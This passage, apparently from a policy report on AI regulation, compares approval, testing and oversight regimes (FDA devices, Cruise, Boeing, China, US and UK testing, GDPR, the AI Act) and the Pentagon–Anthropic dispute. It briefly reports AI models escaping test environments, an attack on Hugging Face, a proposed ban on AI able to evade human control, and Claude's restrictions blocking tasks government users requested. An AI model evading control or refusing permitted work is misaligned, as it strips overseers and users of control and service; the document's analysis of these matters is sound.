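A private regulator can refuse to certify a company, but the refusal has little force unless the law requires a certificate. Only a state can compel any company to hand over information, forbid it to sell a product without approval, and order it to stop. Companies sometimes accept similar controls voluntarily, as American nuclear operators did, but they can also decline.

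The other two powers depend on information. METR and Redwood Research could examine the attack on Hugging Face only within limits that OpenAI had agreed to, and governments were in little better position. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The AI Office has since gained the power to demand documents. A company that gives a false answer to an authority with such a power can also face a penalty for doing so.

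### Approval before sale: medical AI in the United States

American companies generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell AI software meant to diagnose or treat disease. They can get it in three main ways.

| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already lawfully on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the old one |
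| De Novo | A new type with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, given controls that the FDA sets for that type |
| Premarket approval | The highest risk, such as devices that keep patients alive | Safety and effectiveness, usually with evidence from clinical trials |

Nearly all medical AI takes the first route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the FDA's public list, or 96 percent, had 510(k) clearance. The maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans can compare it with an earlier program for the same task, and often needs no new clinical trial. The earlier program may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one.

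The FDA's list of AI-based medical devices grew from 1,451 to 1,614 in the year to September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 76 percent of them, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None uses generative AI. Many people still ask chatbots about their symptoms, but the FDA's authority depends largely on the maker's intended use, so a company selling a general assistant does not need approval just because patients consult it.

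Software also changes after approval. Normally a maker must return to the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would discourage it from retraining a model on better data. Since 2022, American law has let the maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again.

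For example, the plan for the brain scan program might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The maker would have to test each version on scans kept out of training, and could release it only if it still found, say, 95 percent of bleeds. If the plan did not cover children, the maker would need a new application to add them. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, since the company drafts its own rule and the regulator approves it. The approach works for a brain scan program because both sides can say in advance what a good result is. A similar plan for a general-purpose model would have to cover thousands of uses.

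Approval has not guaranteed strong evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Nearly half did not give the study design, and about 95 percent left out patient demographics. Only six devices had data from randomised trials. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but a hospital usually cannot tell from the summary whether a device works on its own patients.

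Another study in the same journal that year, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 devices. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, as did those from publicly traded companies. These figures do not prove that a lack of validation caused the problems, because publicly traded companies may sell to more hospitals, which then find more faults. A recall can also mean a software correction rather than the removal of a product. Still, the number of early recalls suggests that better trials before sale would have revealed some of the faults.

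Even a modest approval process gives the regulator a list of products and their makers, and a legal basis for acting when a product fails. New York City had no such list when it tried to regulate hiring tools.

### The power to stop: Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and started a routine for pulling over to the kerb. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

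Cruise's representatives met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. Senior Cruise staff already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it. The DMV said that it saw video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said that it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had intended the full video to show the dragging without their describing it, and that a poor internet connection may have kept officials in some meetings from seeing all of it. The firm criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators.

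The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and then obtained the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service in the rest of the country.

The fines came much later and were small, about 2.1 million dollars in all. Cruise paid 112,500 dollars to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, and 1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, whose standing order obliges companies to report such crashes. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to a criminal fine of 500,000 dollars. General Motors had spent more than 10 billion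 dollars on Cruise by the time it gave up on the robotaxi business that December. The suspension was one of several reasons, and it did far more damage than the fines could have done.

Because each company had its own permits, the state could also stop Cruise without stopping Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, which went on carrying passengers. Waymo's own researchers later reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers would have had. If that estimate is roughly right, a ban on all driverless cars after the Cruise crash would have caused more injuries than it prevented.

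The permits had not prevented the crash. Less than two months earlier, the utilities commission had voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, despite warnings from the city's fire department. One of the three commissioners in favour had been a lawyer at Cruise. Connections like this make people doubt a regulator's independence, though this one doesn't show that the vote was improper.

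California still requires separate DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the utilities commission. The DMV can suspend a permit at once if it sees an unreasonable risk to the public, and the company can contest the decision afterwards. In 2025 the DMV proposed milder sanctions that it could use before suspension, such as limiting the size of a fleet or the area where it may drive. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has allowed police to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which they previously could not ticket because the car had no driver.

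### Approval handed back to the company: Boeing's 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one sensor, although the aircraft had two. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS before the first crash.

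The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's employees had done much of the work. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to check designs on the agency's behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing belonged to the unit that did this, while the FAA office that supervised them had roughly 45. Until 2009 the FAA had appointed such staff and they had reported to it directly, but under the newer system Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing's managers.

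A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. It also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing staff authorised to represent the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's authorised representatives, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure.

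Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had not understood how the software worked well enough to judge whether it could safely leave the checks to Boeing. The FAA therefore needed detailed knowledge of the software to decide what to delegate, even though delegation was supposed to spare it from acquiring that knowledge.

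The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground the MAX. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and many others had done so.

Under rules Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design. The agency also took back the final inspection of each new MAX. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA responded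 by capping Boeing's production. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of the final certificates again.

There is a serious case for delegating this work to manufacturers. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and 1.8 billion dollars to do it all itself. Airline travel in the United States had also become very safe under a system that relied heavily on manufacturers' staff. The weakness at Boeing was that the careers of the people checking the aircraft depended on managers who wanted it finished. Authorities that rely on AI developers' own tests face the same problem, and most have less experience than the FAA in judging what companies submit.

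### China's check before public release

China requires companies to pass a state check before they offer a chatbot or image generator to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must obtain a security assessment for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and must file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

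The company does the first assessment itself or hires someone to do it. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and unreliable answers. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. Staff must read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and 96 percent of the sample must be acceptable.

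The regulator's provincial office reviews the file, can test the service, and then passes the file to the national authority. The regulator publishes the names of services that pass, and had listed 346 by the end of March 2025. "Filing" is a misleading translation because a company may not launch its service until it has completed the process. A firm that builds a product on a listed model completes a simpler registration.

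China's system shows that a state can check general-purpose models before release without halting the industry. Its numerical thresholds are also clearer than anything in the AI Act. But much of the check concerns what a chatbot may say, including about politics, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would probably not have caught escapes from test environments like the ones in 2026. Approval before release also gives the government a means of censorship, so a democracy has good reason to define the grounds for refusal narrowly.

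### Testing without a statute: the United States and Britain

The US government tests AI models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 after withdrawing an earlier version over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment. The National Security Agency administers classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for AI models.

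In practice, companies may have less choice. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system", which fits ARI's complaint about blocked releases. Outsiders can't determine how much choice companies have, because the White House finished the detailed framework in August without publishing it (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Despite an agreement in September, it later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

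Informal pressure is a poor substitute for a licensing law, under which a company would know what it had to prove and could challenge a refusal in court. Informal pressure provides neither protection, and the public cannot tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

The testers' independence is also in doubt. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department, assesses new models. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

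Congress could have supplied a legal basis. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators would support it.

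Two weeks earlier, the Senate had also blocked a request by John Kennedy, a Republican, for unanimous consent for an "AI Emergency Button Act", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

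Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has a strong international reputation for testing frontier models, but it too depends on the companies' consent. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen if it considers a model more dangerous than the developer does. The committee counted ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

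### The Joint Committee's case for a British regulator

Another parliamentary committee had already proposed a much broader law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from several parties and both Houses, spent more than a year examining whether British law protects people from harm by AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concludes that the protection is "patchy and confused".

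Its main finding is that British law applies to AI mostly once somebody uses it, so responsibility falls more on the user than on the designer. Large developers can pass liability on by contract to customers who know less about the system and are less able to fix it. Several regulators told the committee that they could act only on how organisations use AI. None of the three that Computer Weekly names, including the communications and data protection regulators, can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, compared this with medicines, saying that no developed country would do without a specific regulator for them.

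The committee made 20 formal recommendations. It wants an AI bill that sets stricter duties for riskier systems and requires due diligence from everyone from the developer to the organisation that uses the system. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. A single independent regulator would monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish breaches. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the regulator could also take systems off the market.

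The committee would make some uses of AI illegal, including subliminal techniques and the inappropriate use of biometric data. It would also prohibit the development of very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control".

Putting duties on developers is the strongest part of the plan, because a developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, while an employer that rents a hiring tool can't retrain it. Prior approval is harder to judge. The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024, but those products have narrow purposes and the agency has decades of experience. A new regulator might face far more hiring, credit and benefits systems, with less agreement about what counts as a good result. If the law required approval for all of them, the regulator would need a large staff or end up delegating the work to the companies,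 as the FAA did. It would make more sense to reserve approval for systems whose failures are severe and hard to reverse, and to rely on registration and inspection for the rest.

To enforce the ban on the most powerful systems, the regulator would have to decide before a model is finished whether it could evade control, and there is no reliable test for that. Most leading developers are also outside Britain. The regulator could keep their models off the British market, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from training them.

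The government had two months to respond, until 14 November, but had not done so when campaign groups and researchers published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) on 1 December. The prime minister's preference for international principles before a domestic bill is the closest it has come to replying so far. In July 2024, ministers had promised legislation for the most powerful models.

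### Why regulators fall short

Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. Most EU member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their contact point for the AI Act, and most still had not named one by March 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives national authorities, which will do most of the enforcement, more time to hire. If a country hires nobody, a rejected job applicant there will still have no effective way to complain.

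Governments find it harder to hire experts than ordinary staff, because AI companies can pay experts far more. Britain's institute shows that a state can attract good researchers with interesting work and access to frontier models. But the companies provide that access, and they might withdraw some of it if the institute criticised them harshly. A statutory right of access would remove this worry, though it might also make the companies' staff more guarded in conversation.

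Approval also takes time. A 30-day review is short compared with the development of an aircraft but long in a race between AI developers. Delay can do harm when the product would help people, for example by finding bleeds that doctors miss. The FDA's change plans reduce the delay by having planned changes reviewed at the start. The DMV let companies operate under conditions and acted quickly when something went wrong. That approach is reasonable for a car that can injure a few people at a time, but it would be reckless for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the first failure might be catastrophic.

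Industry can also gain too much influence over its regulator, which economists call capture. This can happen without corruption, because an agency that relies on a company for its information may slowly adopt the company's view of what is safe. The House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request. Publishing test results and the reasons for decisions makes capture easier to notice. The American testing centre's silence matters because secrecy makes both capture and political interference harder to detect.

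A company that checks itself has most of these weaknesses too, along with a direct financial interest in the result. The regulators that failed in these cases also corrected some of their mistakes under outside pressure. Congress could rewrite the FAA's rules after two crashes because the FAA was a public agency whose decisions it could investigate and change.

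## What the law requires of human supervisors

Regulators check an AI system before it is sold or investigate after something has gone wrong. They are not present when the system is used to make decisions about people's jobs, loans and medical care. Several laws therefore require a person to supervise the system while it is in use, but that person's duties differ greatly from one law to another.

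### Three forms of supervision

A person can decide each case, with the system only giving advice. A person can watch the system work and intervene when something looks wrong. Or the system can decide alone, and a person looks at the result only if somebody complains.

| Form | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides each case | Enough to study every case before the decision takes effect | The file itself, not just the system's output | To decide differently from the system |
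| A person watches and can intervene | Enough to notice a fault and act before it does harm | Signs of how the system is working, and its known limits | To override or stop it without asking first |
| A person reviews on complaint | Enough to reconsider while the decision can still be undone | The grounds for the decision and the complainant's side | To reverse the decision |

A recruiter with eight hours for 400 applications has 72 seconds for each. That is enough to agree with a ranking, but hardly enough to read a CV and form an independent view. If software decides and 20 applicants ask for a review, the same eight hours allow 24 minutes per case, but the other rejected applicants get no human attention. Watching the system takes the least time and can reveal different mistakes. A recruiter who looks at the day's results together may notice that the tool has rejected everyone over 60,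 which is hard to see one CV at a time. The same recruiter will probably miss a single unfair rejection.

An organisation can use all three forms and choose between them according to risk. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes this for banks that use AI agents to write software. Before changing the threshold for approving loans, an agent must wait for a person to approve its approach, and a person must also authorise the release. For a change to the bank's mobile app, the agent writes and tests the code alone and a person approves the release. Changes to internal tools go live automatically, with monitoring. If the risk level of a change is uncertain, the strictest treatment applies. Kang estimates that the bank would keep between 84 and 97 percent of the agents' speed, based on a calculation rather than a trial.

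Kang starts from a rule of Thailand's central bank, which since 2025 has required human participation or oversight when banks use AI to approve loans, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals or transfers. The proposal lists the records that should be kept for each treatment. For the loan threshold, these include the reviewer's identity, the times of the review, the reasons for approval and any changes the reviewer made. Without them, an inspector could not tell whether the reviewer did a careful review or approved the loan without one.

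### What the provider must build in

The AI Act's rule on human oversight does not specify which of these forms to use. Its first paragraph, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The supervisor must be prepared for foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider therefore cannot leave a known fault in the system and rely on the supervisor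 to catch it.

The third paragraph makes the amount of supervision depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph lists what the supervisor must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For each item on that list, the right-hand column gives one possible design for a tool that ranks job applicants.

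| What the supervisor must be able to do | Possible design in a ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | A warning that the tool often misjudges foreign degrees, and a chart of rejections by group |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | A screen that asks for the recruiter's own view before it shows the score |
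| Interpret the output correctly | A note that a score of 80 is a position in the ranking, not an 80 percent chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A switch that stops automatic rejection letters and keeps the waiting applications |

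This list requires the provider to make supervision possible, but nothing in it obliges the recruiter to read every CV or ever to disagree with the tool. Limiting the provider's duty in this way is sensible, because a provider cannot control how its customers work, but it means that a well-designed product can have a supervisor who never uses the controls.

The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active participation, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the operator of the system. A stadium that wants to turn away a banned fan would need two employees to compare the pictures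 separately. The Act's explanation, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for a person.

However, EU or national lawmakers can drop the second verifier for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. One person would still have to be involved in many of these cases, because the Act forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded footage.

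### What the deployer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which applies to Annex III systems from December 2027, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. It sets no qualification, no minimum time per case and no limit on how many systems one person may watch, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An employer could argue that a junior recruiter with an hour's training and 400 applications a day meets this requirement, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why it does not.

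Other duties in the same article make supervision more useful. The deployer must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority. It must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Without such notice, rejected applicants may never think to complain, as in New York. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before they introduce a high-risk system at work.

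### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law has limited fully automated decisions for much longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without human intervention. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

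The GDPR normally requires human involvement before a decision is made, but where an exception applies, it allows human review afterwards if the person affected complains. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let that person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide similar safeguards.

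A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software calculate a score and a person at another company sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

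The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a low score. The judges also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have that information.

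The ruling depends heavily on how banks behaved. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about its effect. If loan officers often lent to people with low scores after checking their income and savings, the same score could be mere advice. An employee's signature at the end is therefore not enough to make a decision human. A credit bureau's own legal duties now depend on how carefully each bank's employees assess applicants, which the bureau cannot easily observe or control.

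The court left the German judges to decide whether a national statute authorised credit scoring, and did not ban the practice itself. The judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. The new rules, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

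The larger change is that a British company may now generally make significant decisions by software alone. It must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, remain restricted. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

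If a bank employee confirms every refusal that a credit score suggests without opening the file, both EU and British law would probably treat the refusals as automated, because the employee's involvement is not meaningful. In the EU, the bank must then qualify for one of the exceptions. In Britain it usually does not have to, and an applicant who wants a person to review the refusal has to ask afterwards.

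The government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to remove obstacles to innovation, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The law firm adds that automated decisions can be faster and more consistent. Consistency also helps applicants, because two loan officers may treat identical applications differently. While Parliament was considering the bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the bill would take away an existing right for every decision made without sensitive data. This objection is strongest for people who are least likely to complain, because a right to request a review helps only those who use it, while a right to be judged by a person applies automatically.

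The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes meaningful involvement more precisely than the statute does. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the person to review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. Designing the software or entering the data does not count. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because some decisions would go through without review. If a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, a warning can still be a human decision as long as a manager reviews the data and decides whether to send it.

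The ICO's (2026) assessment of the draft's likely effects mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities with the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture.

The same act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at it.

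### A clinician for every refusal of care

California's rule for health insurance is much more specific. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) has barred insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that judgement. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

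The act requires the most demanding form of supervision, in which a person with legally prescribed qualifications decides each case. The rule applies only to refusals, so if software approves a scan, no doctor needs to spend time on it. It does not cover refusals made because the policy excludes a treatment, since those are questions of contract rather than medicine. The act also sets no minimum time for a review, so its effect depends on how many cases an insurer gives each clinician.

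### Human judgment over the use of force

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons sounds similar but requires much less. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The research service explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon.

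Military writers use "human in the loop" for a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected. With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects targets, but an operator can monitor it and halt an attack. With a "human out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. The directive permits all three. A commander could study an area, decide that using a weapon there would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and launch it without approving any particular target.

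The directive is the department's own policy, and Congress has not made its requirements law. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing it, and must report to them on autonomous weapons every year until 2029. If the department weakened the directive, Congress would therefore find out, but probably only after the change had taken effect.

### A company stricter than its government

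In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a company rule that was stricter than this policy. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces used its model Claude for tasks including intelligence analysis and operational planning. The department asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

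Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that autonomous weapons may one day be critical for national defence, but argues that today's models are not reliable enough and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He adds that such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained troops. Amodei had offered to work with the department on reliability, but it declined. Anthropic later stressed that operational decisions were the military's job and that it objected to only two broad types of use.

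The government replied that a supplier must not decide what the military may do. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company cannot both become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

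On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. The judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

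In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users had requested. The judges held that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026)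 considers a rehearing likely.

The government has the better argument about who should decide. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and a military that depends on software needs to know what the software will do. But its argument would be stronger if Congress had set the limits, because the Pentagon wants freedom to do whatever is lawful in a field where Congress has legislated very little. Anthropic has the better argument about reliability, since it knows its model's faults, and the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of such weapons but could not ensure that a person stays in charge of them, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor.

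### Why the law asks for a person at all

Laws require human supervisors for three main reasons: accuracy, accountability and dignity. Each calls for a different kind of supervision.

A supervisor improves accuracy only by knowing or noticing something the system has missed. A doctor may learn from a patient's history why the usual treatment would fail, which is a good reason for a clinician to decide each refusal. When a system's errors follow a pattern, as with a tool that rejects older applicants, monitoring the overall results may work better than reviewing each decision. If software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person correcting it, accuracy is a reason to leave the person out. The GDPR relies first on sound statistical methods and technical safeguards to reduce errors. Experiments are needed to measure how often supervisors catch mistakes.

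Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and bear the consequences of making it. That person needs real authority, and investigators need records of what the person knew and did. The accountable person does not have to decide every case. A commander can answer for sending an autonomous weapon into a town, and a bank's director can answer for the score below which the bank refuses loans. A junior employee who confirms 400 results a day is a poor choice, because they would take the blame for a system that only managers could change.

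Dignity concerns how an institution treats the person it judges. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a loan may have a reason that the forms did not ask about, such as a year of missed payments during a serious illness. To be heard, that person needs a reviewer who listens, can understand the reason and can change the result. Better software does not remove this need, because being heard matters even when the software was right. Reviewing decisions when people complain can meet the need well, often better than having an official approve each case without speaking to the applicant. But the review has to happen while the harm can still be undone. Someone killed by an autonomous weapon cannot appeal, so a person would have to judge before each attack whether, for example, the target is trying to surrender.

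An employer that takes all three reasons seriously would need someone to check the ranking tool's results for patterns, a manager who is accountable for how the company uses it, and a reviewer whom rejected applicants can contact. A single recruiter who glances at every ranking would not do any of these jobs well.

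## How well human supervisors catch errors

Human supervisors miss some of an AI system's errors and replace some of its correct results with wrong ones. They improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce. A law can give supervisors time, information and authority, but this does not guarantee that their corrections will be right.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

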